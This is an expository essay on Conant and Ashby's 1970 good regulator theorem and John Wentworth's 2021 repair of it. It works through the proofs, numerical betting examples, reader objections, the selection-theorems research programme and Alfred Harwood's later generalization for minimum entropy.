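# John Wentworth's "Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem": when must a regulator contain a model of its environment?

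## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. In February 2021, John Wentworth argued in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their proof does not support their title. He then proved a different theorem, in which a regulator with limited memory has to store exactly what its observations imply about the system.

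Roger Conant and Ross Ashby both worked at the University of Illinois, Ashby in its Biological Computers Laboratory. Other engineers and scientists were modeling systems as varied as the air traffic over New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, but they treated modeling as a useful option that some better method might replace. Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that regulation requires a model, so that designers could start building one without fear of wasting the effort. They also wanted to apply the result to the brain, which would have to model its surroundings to keep an animal alive. Neurophysiologists would then know what to look for.

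The paper had been cited over 1,700 times by 2024, according to Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary for the Santa Fe Institute's collection of foundational papers in complexity science, James Crutchfield connects it to present-day research on complex systems, which he regards as a revival of cybernetics. The philosopher Imran Thobani documents in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists cite the theorem as proof that a good controller needs an internal model.

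### Three variables and a measure of spread

The system, S, is the part of the world that the regulator has to cope with. It varies at random, with a fixed probability p(s) for each state s. The regulator produces an output, R. Together, S and R fully determine the outcome that someone wants regulated, Z = ψ(R, S), where ψ (psi) is a fixed function. In Harwood's example, S is the outdoor temperature, R is what a thermostat does with the heating, and Z is the room temperature.

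In the theorem, a regulator is a table of conditional probabilities. The entry P(r₂|s₅) = 0.9 means that when the system is in state s₅, the regulator produces output r₂ nine times out of ten. Designing a regulator means filling in the table. Two devices with the same table count as the same regulator, even if their internal workings differ.

What makes a table good? Conant and Ashby first describe a standard on which some outcomes count as good and the regulator has to reach one of them whatever happens. Their illustration is a hunter, whose brain regulates well if the shot hits the pheasant at any angle of flight, in any wind and any light. For the proof they switch to another standard, a choice that later critics disputed: the best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is,

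H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes z and the unit is the bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die 3 bits. Conant and Ashby liked the measure because it works even where one can only sort outcomes into kinds, as with the species of fish in a trawler's net.

### The theorem and its proof

For a fixed function ψ and fixed probabilities of the states of S, any regulator that minimizes H(Z) and has no needless randomness has an output that is a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S) for some mapping h. It always produces the same output h(s) when the system is in state s, so every entry in the table is 0 or 1.

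The proof has two steps, and the first does nearly all the work. It is a lemma: under an optimal regulator, Z is a function of S. Suppose it were not. Then in some state s, which occurs with positive probability, the regulator sometimes produces r₁, which leads to an outcome a, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome b. Add up the probability of a and of b over all the states of the system, and let a be the likelier of the two (if they tie, either will do). Now change the regulator slightly, so that in state s it produces r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less often. A small amount of probability, δ, moves from b to a. Every other outcome keeps the probability it had, so only two terms in the entropy change, and the rate of change is

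dH/dδ = log₂[(p(b) − δ) / (p(a) + δ)].

When δ is above zero, the fraction is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. The original regulator therefore did not have the lowest possible entropy, which contradicts the assumption that it was optimal.

To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption matters little, since the argument deals with one optimal regulator at a time.

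The lemma still allows the regulator to choose randomly between several outputs in a given state, provided that they all lead to the same outcome. In the second step, Conant and Ashby pick one of these outputs for each state, give it probability 1 and drop the others. This does not change Z, so its entropy stays at the minimum, and the regulator becomes a mapping from S to R. They call regulators that keep the randomness "unnecessarily complex".

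Because of this second step, the result does not cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, and say only that these are unnecessarily complex. Thobani reads "simplest" as minimising H(R|S), the uncertainty about R that remains once S is known, which is zero exactly when R is a function of S. He doubts that this measures simplicity of design, because a noiseless device can be harder to build than a slightly noisy one. The result does hold for every optimal regulator if different outputs always lead to different outcomes in a given state. The lemma alone then implies that R is a function of S, so the appeal to simplicity is not needed.

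### A worked example

Harwood illustrates the proof with a system of three equally likely states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. In s₁, output r₁ leads to outcome z₁ and output r₂ leads to z₃. In s₂, outputs r₂ and r₃ both lead to z₁. In s₃, at least one output also leads to z₁.

Take a regulator that secures z₁ in s₂ and s₃ but tosses a fair coin between r₁ and r₂ in s₁. It gets z₃ in half of the cases where s₁ comes up, so z₃ has probability 1/6 and z₁ has 5/6. The entropy is

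(5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

By the lemma, this regulator's entropy can be lowered, because two of its outputs in the same state lead to different outcomes. Since z₁ is the likelier outcome overall, probability should move from r₂ to r₁. Moving all of it makes z₁ certain and brings the entropy to 0 bits. A different regulator could always produce r₁ in s₁ but toss a coin between r₂ and r₃ in s₂. Its entropy is already 0 bits, because both r₂ and r₃ lead to z₁ in s₂, so only the second step of the proof changes it, by removing the coin toss.

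The example is easy because one outcome is available in every state. When no outcome is, the best mapping can depend on how likely the states are. Suppose the regulator can steer s₁ to outcome a or outcome b, while s₂ always leads to a and s₃ always leads to b. Let the probabilities of the three states be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Choosing a in s₁ gives a total probability of 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b, an entropy of about 0.72 bits. Choosing b gives 0.4 to a and 0.6 to b, about 0.97 bits, so a is the better choice. If the probabilities of s₂ and s₃ are swapped, b becomes the better choice, although nothing about s₁ has changed. Entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the right output in one state depends on what happens in the others. Conant and Ashby allow for this when they remark that the mapping h will change if the statistics of S drift over time.

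### Why this falls short of the title

Wentworth wrote that this "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that making a model ordinarily means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about them, and the regulator in the proof has nothing to reconstruct. Conant and Ashby begin with a diagram in which a disturbance, such as snow at an airport, acts separately on the system and on the regulator. A regulator in that situation might have to work out the system's state from what reaches it. But the proof is about P(R|S). It adjusts the regulator's output in one state s and leaves the output in every other state alone, which is possible only if the regulator can tell s apart from all the other states. In effect, the regulator receives the system's exact state as its input. Wentworth charges that Conant and Ashby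 replaced the original problem with one that is not equivalent, without mentioning the change.

Conant and Ashby would probably have disputed this. They note that their proof leaves out the regulator's inputs, and they take the theorem to cover several arrangements, including control by error, in which the regulator reacts to disturbances only through their effects. They thought error control primitive, since something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. A cow in icy air does better because nerves in its skin detect the cold, and it produces more heat before its blood has cooled. Still, much real control works by error. Under Harwood's post, the reader Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary room thermostat measures the room's temperature, Z, and has no access to S, so in his view the theorem does not apply to it. Harwood replied that one can lay out the feedback loop as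 a chain of separate time steps, but Kennaway was not persuaded.

If the regulator does receive S, the definition of "model" includes almost anything. Wentworth's example is the identity function, a regulator that outputs its input unchanged, so that R = S. Such a regulator can be optimal, for instance when the outcome is the same whenever the output matches the state. It counts as a model even if the system is very complicated and the regulator is just a piece of wire.

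Under the theorem, a constant output also counts as a model. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. S is the position of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, and Z is whether the ball goes in. Every regulator here is optimal, and a simplest one holds the putter at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of S, so the fixed putter counts as a model of the hole's position, even though nobody could learn anything about the hole from looking at the putter.

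The abstract of the 1970 paper makes a stronger claim, that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism is usually a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, and neither property follows from the proof, since h may send many states to the same output. Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. Their examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, through relief models with exaggerated heights, to subway maps on which only the connections are right, and they find no natural line between models and other things. They admit that it might seem possible to prove any claim of this kind by adjusting the definitions, and the definition they settle on is very weak.

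Even if h were one-to-one, a deeper gap would remain between the theorem and its title. The theorem constrains how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, while the title suggests a result about what is inside the regulator. A device could meet the theorem's condition with a printed list that pairs each state with an output, or with a tangle of wiring in which no part represents anything in the system. Wentworth grants that every simplest optimal regulator is *equivalent* to one that first works out the system's state and then chooses its output from that, but it does not follow that the regulator does this internally. The corollary about the brain needs this missing step, so Conant and Ashby were wrong to conclude that there could "no longer be question" about whether the brain models its environment. Harwood's generous reading is that the theorem gives a necessary but not sufficient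 condition for modelling, though he would rather treat it as a neat fact about random variables and entropy.

### Baez's reading and the internal model principle

Readers had trouble with the paper well before 2021. In 2016 the mathematical physicist John Baez tried to reconstruct the theorem in "The Internal Model Principle", a post on his blog Azimuth, but got stuck. He found that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state their assumptions or conclusions, so he guessed at the theorem's essential core and worked from that. He, too, doubted that the paper proved what it set out to prove.

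The internal model principle in Baez's title is a separate result from control theory, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham set out in 1976. Under this principle, a controller that keeps tracking a signal perfectly when the system's parameters shift must use feedback from its errors and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the signal. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states a version for plain sets and functions. In that version, the controller runs on its own for as long as tracking is perfect, and its states then correspond one to one with those of the outside world. That rules out a constant output like the golfer's whenever the outside world has more than one state. Thobani argues that the condition is still too weak, because a bicycle's suspension spring can satisfy it by changing length with the height of the ground under the wheel, yet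 cannot predict the next bump.

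## Wentworth's 2021 repair, step by step

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth tries to repair the weak notion of a model and the assumption of perfect knowledge. He also replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, which he presents as a more familiar standard, not a correction. He makes the changes one at a time. The early versions keep most of the original theorem's meaning and, like it, constrain only what a regulator does, while the last version is about what the regulator stores.

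### Readings in place of the state

Let S be the temperature of a room and X a photograph of a thermometer on its wall. Wentworth assumes that the regulator receives X rather than S, and that X determines S exactly, so S = g(X) for some function g. Photographs taken in different light and from different angles can show the same temperature, so g may map many values of X to one value of S.

The 1970 proof works here with little change. By the original lemma, a regulator is not optimal if its responses to two photographs of the same temperature lead to different outcomes. Conant and Ashby's simplicity condition removes any differences between responses that don't affect the outcome. R is therefore a function of S, even though the regulator never receives S.

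This is a real constraint, unlike the original one. A wire that passes its input on unchanged no longer counts as a model, because its output would vary with the lighting of the photograph. A device whose output is constant still counts. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby probably had this version in mind.

### Expected utility and imperfect observations

Most observations leave some doubt about the state, so Wentworth gives each outcome z a utility u(z), a number that measures how good it is, and looks for the regulator with the highest average utility. He also lets chance affect the outcome. In the 1970 setup, Z had to be a fixed function of R and S. Counting every source of chance as part of S always meets this requirement, but a regulator with perfect knowledge of S would then have to foresee every chance event. Allowing the regulator's knowledge to be imperfect removes that need.

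Write U(r, s) for the average utility that results when the regulator produces output r in state s. The expected utility of a regulator with the table P(r|x) is

Σₓ P(x) Σᵣ P(r|x) Σₛ P(s|x) U(r, s).

The outer sum has one term for each value of X, and the regulator's response to one observation appears in no other term. One can therefore find the best response to each x separately, by choosing the output r that maximizes

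Σₛ P(s|x) U(r, s).

Here x appears only in P(s|x), the *posterior*, which is the probability distribution over system states given the regulator's observation. Two observations with the same posterior therefore have the same best outputs. If several outputs tie for best, a regulator could still pick different ones for the two observations, but Wentworth counts this as unnecessary complexity in Conant and Ashby's sense. So a simplest optimal regulator's response depends on X only through the posterior. When X determines S, the posterior puts all its probability on one state, and R is again a function of S.

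Entropy does not split up in this way, because the right output in one state can depend on what happens in the others. Wentworth left open whether the result also holds when the goal is to minimize entropy.

Nayebi points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) that classical work on control under uncertainty had already shown that an optimal controller can work from the posterior alone. That work had not shown that a controller must contain the posterior or anything like it. Wentworth's first two versions don't show this either, because, like the 1970 theorem, they constrain only how outputs depend on inputs, so a printed list could still satisfy them. Alfred Harwood notes in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that the expected-utility version has this limit.

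### A regulator with a memory

To get a result about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth divides the regulator into two stages with a memory between them. The regulator first receives X, keeps some of the information in a memory M, and loses the rest. Later it receives a second observation Y and chooses R using M and Y. A scout is in this position if he must survey a valley and write his report before he learns whether the army plans to camp there, defend it or march through.

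In the causal diagram, arrows run from X to M, from M and Y to R, and from S, R and Y to the outcome Z. X carries information about S but affects Z only through the regulator. Y also affects Z directly, because it determines which outcomes follow from which outputs in which states. Wentworth says that Y chooses the "game". In his formula for expected utility, the probability of Y is a separate factor that depends on neither X nor S. Observing Y therefore adds nothing to what the regulator can infer about the system, and only changes what the regulator should do about it.

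Wentworth requires the memory to retain enough information for the regulator to play optimally in whichever game comes up, but no more than that. Together, these requirements force the regulator to contain a model. He compares this to an argument in *Risks From Learned Optimization*, a machine learning paper, that a similar constraint on information can force a trained system to contain an optimizer of its own.

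### The proof

Take one observation x, and call the regulator's full list of responses to it, with an entry for every y, its strategy for x. In game y the regulator should choose the output r that maximizes

Σₛ P(s|x) U_y(r, s),

where U_y(r, s) is the average utility of output r in state s when the game is y. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal strategy for each x. He also assumes that every variable has finitely many values, a restriction that he says one can lift by taking limits.

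Suppose x and x′ have the same posterior. Then the expression to maximize is the same for both in every game. Since each maximization problem has only one solution, the strategies for x and x′ are the same.

The converse needs an assumption about the games, because if the regulator always faced one trivial game, the same strategy might be best under every posterior. Wentworth calls a set of games "sufficiently rich" if, for any two values of X with different posteriors, at least one value of Y makes the optimal responses differ. Different pairs can rely on different values of Y. With a sufficiently rich set of games, values of X with different posteriors always have different optimal strategies.

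Everything that reaches R from X passes through the memory, M. If M(x) = M(x′), the regulator has to treat x and x′ alike in every game. But if x and x′ lead to different posteriors, an optimal regulator must treat them differently in some game, so M(x) and M(x′) must differ.

The last step is to show that M separates nothing else. Suppose x and x′ have the same posterior but lead to different memory states, which occur with probabilities p and q. Both states go with the same strategy, so the regulator can merge them without losing any utility. The merger lowers the entropy of M by

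p log₂((p + q)/p) + q log₂((p + q)/q)

bits. This is always more than zero, so the original memory held more information than it needed.

It follows that M(x) = M(x′) if and only if x and x′ have the same posterior. Wentworth describes this as M being isomorphic to the posterior, and this time the proof does establish the one-to-one correspondence. It doesn't specify the encoding, so a memory could hold the probabilities as numbers or just assign a colour to each posterior. A later commenter disputed whether M alone stores the whole posterior.

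The proof depends heavily on the richness condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. In principle, though, the condition is easy to satisfy. If two posteriors differ, they give different probabilities to some state s. The regulator should then take a bet that pays 1 if S = s, at a price between those two probabilities, under one posterior and refuse it under the other. When there are finitely many posteriors, a finite list of such bets satisfies the condition. It is much less clear how often a real regulator's surroundings offer that much variety.

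### Two readings and two bets

Let S be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let X be two independent readings of S, each correct 80% of the time. The chance of two 1s is 0.64 if S is 1 and 0.04 if S is 0, so the posterior probability of S = 1 after two 1s is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. After two 0s it is about 0.06. If the readings disagree, they cancel out and the posterior is 0.5, whichever reading was the 1.

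The regulator can then take a bet that pays 1 if S = 1, and Y sets the price at either 0.3 or 0.7. The regulator should take the bet whenever the posterior probability of S = 1 is higher than the price.

| Readings | Probability of these readings | Posterior for S = 1 | Bet at 0.3 | Bet at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.34 | 0.94 | take | take |
| 01 or 10 | 0.32 | 0.5 | take | refuse |
| 00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | refuse | refuse |

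The three posteriors require three different strategies, so the memory needs three states. Its entropy is 1.58 bits, compared with 1.90 bits for X. The regulator saves 0.32 bits by discarding which of two conflicting readings was the 1. It cannot discard anything more without sometimes making the wrong choice.

If Y always offers the bet at 0.7, the regulator should take it after two 1s and refuse it otherwise. It then needs only two memory states, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. The posteriors 0.5 and 0.06 share a state, so the memory doesn't record whether the readings disagreed or were both 0.

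Whether a set of games is rich also depends on what the regulator can observe. If it gets a third independent reading of the same quality, the posterior for S = 1 is about 0.98, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.02 after three, two, one or zero 1s. None of these lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the regulator should take either bet after two or three 1s and refuse both otherwise. It needs only two memory states, or 1 bit, which is less than it needed with two readings, even though there are four posteriors instead of three. Bets at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would make the set rich again, and the memory would have to distinguish all four posteriors.

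The theorem also doesn't depend on how much a regulator loses by making a mistake. With two readings, as before, and two equally likely prices, a regulator with three memory states gains 0.182 per round on average. One with two states, which remembers only whether both readings were 1, gains 0.150. If the bet at 0.3 comes up only once in a thousand rounds, the difference shrinks to 0.000064 per round. An optimal regulator still needs the third state, because the proof requires perfect play in every game that can occur.

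### When several strategies are equally good

In these examples the price never equals the posterior, so the regulator always has a single best choice. Wentworth says this uniqueness only simplifies the proof, and that requiring minimal information can replace it.

A short argument supports his claim for observations with equal posteriors. Suppose x and x′ have the same posterior but lead to different memory states. A strategy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other, so the regulator can move either observation into the other's memory state without making regulation worse. If it moves an observation from the less likely state to the more likely one, the entropy of M falls, for the same reason as in Conant and Ashby's lemma. A memory with minimal information therefore assigns both observations to the same state.

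For observations with different posteriors, the definition of a rich game has to be stricter. To force the memory to separate two posteriors, there has to be a game in which no choice is optimal under both. It is not enough for the sets of optimal choices to differ. Suppose that, with two readings, Y always offers a single bet at a price of 0.5. The regulator should take it after two 1s and refuse it after two 0s. When the readings disagree, both choices are equally good. The set of optimal choices is different under each of the three posteriors, but a regulator can still play perfectly with two memory states by treating disagreement the same as two 1s.

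### The minimal map theorem

Before giving the proof, Wentworth argues for the conclusion informally, using an earlier result he calls the Minimal Map Theorem. His *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) states the theorem in terms of sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps everything the data imply about the quantity of interest. For example, to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, one needs only the mean and variance of the sample, however large the sample. In the betting example, the number of 1s is a sufficient statistic for S.

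According to the Minimal Map Theorem, the posterior is a sufficient statistic, and any other sufficient statistic determines it. It is therefore the smallest summary that keeps all the relevant information.

The proof that the posterior is the smallest summary that keeps all the information about S uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Processing X into a summary g(X) can never add information about S, and it preserves all the information only if X provides no more once we know g(X). In that case P(s|x) = P(s|g(x)), so we can calculate the posterior from g(x) alone.

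In the regulator's case, a rich set of games forces M to keep all the information in X about S. No game can require more, because the outcome depends on S and not directly on X. The smallest memory that meets this requirement is the posterior, up to a relabelling. The Minimal Map Theorem takes the aim of keeping all the information about S as given, while the regulator theorem derives it from the need to act well in games that the regulator cannot yet identify.

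### Four conditions and a diagram

Wentworth ends the post with four conditions under which a regulator has to use a model internally. The regulator must make decisions that maximize expected utility. Information must arrive in more than one portion, so the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides. If the price of the bet arrived with the readings, the regulator could choose at once and remember nothing.

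The regulator must also store or pass on no more information than it needs to bet perfectly. Without this condition, it could copy both readings into its memory and still bet perfectly. One could calculate the posterior from that memory, but the memory would also record the order of the readings, which is irrelevant to S. The remaining condition is that later information determines which of many games the regulator plays, and that these games meet the exact definition of richness.

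The theorem also assumes that the agent's subsystems follow the causal diagram, and then justifies calling one of them the "model", as Wentworth says in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, a September 2021 survey of results about the kinds of agents that selection favours. To apply the theorem to a real device, one would first have to find a part that carries everything the device retains about X, and then show that something keeps the amount of information in that part to a minimum.

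## Objections, corrections and the selection-theorems programme, 2021 to 2025

In the comments on his post, Wentworth called the repaired theorem a side project. He was mainly interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of a system and not just its behaviour. His theorem doesn't answer this, because a regulator could store a posterior as a list of numbers in which no part corresponds to any part of the world.

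Wentworth came to the question partly from biology. In a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*), he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards sugar. Measurements of sugar are very noisy at that scale, so the cell has to follow the concentration over time. In his simplified account, molecules on the cell's surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar, and the number of phosphate groups drifts back to a baseline if the concentration stays level. A high number means the sugar is increasing, so the cell keeps swimming. If the number is low, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say the cell keeps a model of its surroundings and uses it to make decisions, but nothing in their equations is labelled "model" or "goal". Wentworth wanted a way to find the model from the equations.

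Wentworth's theorem can't show that *E. coli* must contain a model of its environment. A later sugar reading gives the cell more information about where the sugar is, whereas the theorem's later input, Y, only determines the game. The richness condition also fails, because swimming towards food is more or less a single game.

### What Wentworth wanted from selection theorems

Wentworth set out a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (September 2021). A selection theorem is a result about what kinds of agents a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, machine learning training or competition for profit. Wentworth describes a kind of agent by its "type signature", which covers the data structures that represent the agent, the inputs and outputs of its parts, and how these correspond to the underlying physical system. A typical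 theorem assumes some of these and derives the rest.

Wentworth suggested that one way to make progress is to apply an existing theorem to a real system and see where it fails. Standard results imply that a system maximizes some expected utility if nobody can exploit it for a sure gain. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, but the trades a market will accept can depend on how it reached its present holdings, so no single utility function describes it. Wentworth concluded that a market is more like a committee of maximizers than a single maximizer. Another way he suggested is to fix a theorem that has a "giant gaping hole", and his example was the regulator theorem.

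In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth reads the regulator theorem as a result about a process that favours good outcomes and small memories. The theorem derives the representation, a probability distribution over states of the system.

In October 2021, Wentworth explained in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* that he was looking for a stronger result. Evolution can't reach a perfect design if every slightly different design fails, so he wanted theorems about designs that still work after small changes to their parameters or environment. He hoped to show that such designs contain separate modules for a world model, goals and search.

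In the same post he called the regulator theorem's limit on memory "somewhat-artificial", because the proof includes no selection process. He contrasted it with the argument in *Risks From Learned Optimization* that choices made during training have to suit every environment a system might meet, while later choices can use what the system has observed. If the best choice varies a lot between environments, training should therefore favour systems that delay their choices. The regulator theorem includes this delay, but it assumes the separate memory and the pressure to keep it small.

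Without that pressure, one could still work out the posterior from the memory, but the separate memory is harder to do without. One commenter proposed recording a system's internal state at two times and looking for whatever persists between them. This would always find something to call M, but M might be the system's entire internal state, in which case one would learn nothing from the theorem about how the system is organized.

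Reviewing the selection-theorems programme about two years later, Thomas Kwa found it valuable but had seen little research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field. Another reviewer, who posts as DragonGod, was enthusiastic but doubted that theorems about agents would cover every system that matters. DragonGod's reason was that a language model trained only to predict text may not be an agent in the usual sense.

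### Low entropy and good outcomes

In a comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader objected to Wentworth's claim that the 1970 theorem's use of minimum entropy was a choice and not a flaw. The reader's example was a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them and succeeds 70% of the time produces an outcome with an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the regulator does nothing, the streets are certain to be full of garbage and the entropy is zero, so the regulator that does nothing is the good one by Conant and Ashby's standard.

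Another reader replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby never equated low entropy with high utility. That is a fair account of their proof, but they introduced regulation with the example of a hunter who has to hit a pheasant, and the outcomes also have zero entropy if the hunter always misses in the same way.

Wentworth's own defence was that one can turn a problem about utility into one about entropy. One subtracts a constant from all the utilities so that they are negative, then attaches to each outcome z a record of coin tosses with an entropy of −u(z) bits. An outcome with a utility of −2.5, for example, gets two fair tosses and one toss of a biased coin with half a bit of entropy. Worse outcomes therefore come with more entropy. Wentworth claimed that minimizing the entropy of Z′, the outcome together with its tosses, is equivalent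 to maximizing expected utility.

A later commenter found that this is not quite right. The entropy of Z′ is

H(Z′) = H(Z) + H(Z′|Z) = H(Z) − E[u(Z)],

so the regulator also has a reason to make Z itself predictable. Suppose one output leads to a or b with equal chance, each with a utility of −1, and another output always leads to c, with a utility of −1.5. The first output has the higher expected utility, but it gives Z′ an entropy of 2 bits, against 1.5 bits for c.

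The commenter removed the extra term by adding −log₂ p(z) to the utility of each outcome. The utility of an outcome then depends on how likely the regulator makes it, which the commenter thought a little strange. A simpler fix is to multiply all the utilities by a large number m before adding the coin tosses. With n possible outcomes, H(Z) is at most log₂ n, so a regulator that minimizes the entropy of Z′ comes within log₂(n)/m of the best expected utility. In the example, tripling the utilities is enough, because the better output then gives 4 bits and c gives 4.5.

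So entropy can serve as a standard of success if one measures it on a suitable variable. The garbage example still counts against the 1970 paper, which includes no such step. As Wentworth conceded, the paper's proof wouldn't cover Z′ anyway, because it requires R and S to determine the outcome completely, and the coin tosses add randomness.

### Neural networks

One reader thought the theorem came close to proving an important claim about AI, that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. In this reader's sketch of the argument, training strengthens the parts of a network that make nearly optimal decisions, and the best of these will compress early information and hold it until later information arrives. The reader accepted that a training set might not be varied enough to meet the richness condition exactly, but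 expected a network to store whatever had affected its performance so far.

Wentworth called the sketch basically correct. He added that someone would have to decide what counts as the system, the memory, the two observations and the outcome in each type of network, and he expected this to be possible for most types in use. He was willing to help with a paper on the subject but didn't plan to write one.

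Both of them went further than the proof, which covers only perfect play, not nearly optimal networks. In the betting example, when one of the two prices was rare, a third memory state was worth only 0.000064 per round, so training would barely favour it.

Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, using the training of a network as the example. X is the training data, M is the network's weights, and the network later has to classify new images without access to the training data. Wentworth asked for several changes. He said S should be whatever the network is meant to predict, and the memory holds the information in X that is relevant to S, not all the information in S, most of which the regulator may never receive. He also said that requiring every aspect of S to affect the outcome is not enough, because the regulator needs to remember a difference only if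 it changes the best strategy. Finally, he wanted the summary to make clear that information arrives in two steps and that the later information determines the game.

Shah had taken S to be a function of X, which would eliminate some of these distinctions. Wentworth pointed out that his post drops that assumption. Shah revised the summary, and Wentworth called the result "good enough".

Shah's example fits the two steps well, because a network has to keep what it learned in training until it receives a new image. But it fits the minimal memory badly, because ordinary training doesn't reduce the information in the weights to the minimum, and large networks memorize some of their training examples. At most, then, one could hope to calculate a posterior from the weights.

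### Does the memory contain the posterior?

Wentworth ended his proof by writing that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". The forum user paulom disputed this in *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post about when agents with different goals will want to keep the same information. The theorem shows that M separates two observations exactly when their posteriors differ. The memory states are only labels, and different systems can lead to the same labels.

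The example with two readings and two bets, priced at 0.3 and 0.7, tests Wentworth's theorem on this point. The posteriors for S = 1 are about 0.94, 0.5 and 0.06 when the readings are 80% accurate, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 when they are 75% accurate. In both cases the regulator needs the same three memory states and should make the same bets, so its memory doesn't show whether "two 1s" stands for 0.94 or 0.9.

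According to paulom, the agent as a whole must still contain the posterior, since it has to know what each memory state implies about S to choose well. This knowledge doesn't have to come from the observation, because a designer could build it in beforehand. But paulom has in mind an agent that can pursue any goal defined on its actions and the states of S, and a regulator that faces only two bets needs much less. The best regulator is identical whether the readings are 75% or 80% accurate. Someone who knew its complete design could infer only that one posterior lies above 0.7, one between 0.3 and 0.7, and one below 0.3. Adding a bet at a price of 0.92 would distinguish the two cases, because the regulator should take it at a posterior of 0.94 and refuse it at 0.9. Determining the posteriors exactly would require bets at every price.

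Wentworth's proof is unaffected because it concerns only which observations the memory must distinguish. But a set of games can be rich enough for his theorem without requiring the regulator to contain the probabilities themselves.

*Natural Abstraction* also covers memories too small to separate every posterior. If the regulator in the betting example has only two memory states, it must group conflicting readings with two 0s to do best on the bet at 0.7, but with two 1s to do best on the bet at 0.3, so no two-state memory is best for both bets.

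For a single goal, a little more memory can completely change what the regulator should store. Suppose X is a random square on a grid of three rows and four columns, and the regulator earns 4 points for naming the row correctly or 5 for naming the column, but can name only one. With three memory states it should remember the row, which always earns 4, because remembering three of the four columns would earn 3.75 on average. With four states it should remember the column and forget the row. A regulator that is short of memory doesn't necessarily keep a less detailed version of what it would store with more memory.

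### Harwood's proof for minimum entropy

Wentworth had left open whether a regulator with imperfect knowledge must also base its output on the posterior when the goal is to minimize entropy. The question is difficult because, under that goal, the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to the others.

In January 2025, Alfred Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result holds anyway. In his setup, the regulator receives an input X, which may reveal only part of the state, such as the first five bits of a ten-bit string. Chance may also affect the outcome, so his theorem covers variables like Z′ that the 1970 proof excludes.

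Suppose that after observation x the regulator sometimes produces r₁ and sometimes r₂. Hold everything else about it fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of Z if the regulator always produced r₁ in these cases, and B the distribution if it always produced r₂. If q is the share of these cases in which it actually produces r₁, the distribution of Z is the mixture qA + (1 − q)B. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts:

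H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

When A and B differ and q is strictly between 0 and 1, the left side is strictly greater. The mixture then has more entropy than at least one of A and B, so the regulator could do better by always choosing the corresponding output. An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only if A and B are the same. In that case the randomness is unnecessary complexity in Conant and Ashby's sense, and removing it makes R a function of X.

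It remains to show that R depends only on the posterior. Harwood says that a similar argument works, and one can fill it in as follows. Suppose x and x′ have the same posterior, but the regulator produces r₁ after x and r₂ after x′. Because the posteriors are the same, any given output leads to the same distribution of outcomes after either observation. The regulator is therefore equivalent to one that receives a single observation and chooses r₁ with probability q = P(x)/(P(x) + P(x′)) and r₂ otherwise. By the same inequality, it could lower the entropy by choosing one output for both, unless r₁ and r₂ lead to the same distribution of outcomes. If they do, simplicity again requires a single output.

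The proof avoids Wentworth's difficulty because A and B are distributions over everything that can happen, including the outcomes of all the other observations. The best output for a given posterior can still depend on those other observations and on how common they are. Harwood's theorem, like the 1970 theorem, constrains only behaviour.

### Thermostats

A commenter under Harwood's post asked for a practical example, and Harwood replied that he couldn't think of one that would meet all the commenter's concerns. The commenter's own example was a thermostat, which keeps a room at whatever temperature the user sets without modelling or learning anything. Richard Kennaway had already raised the same example under Harwood's earlier explainer.

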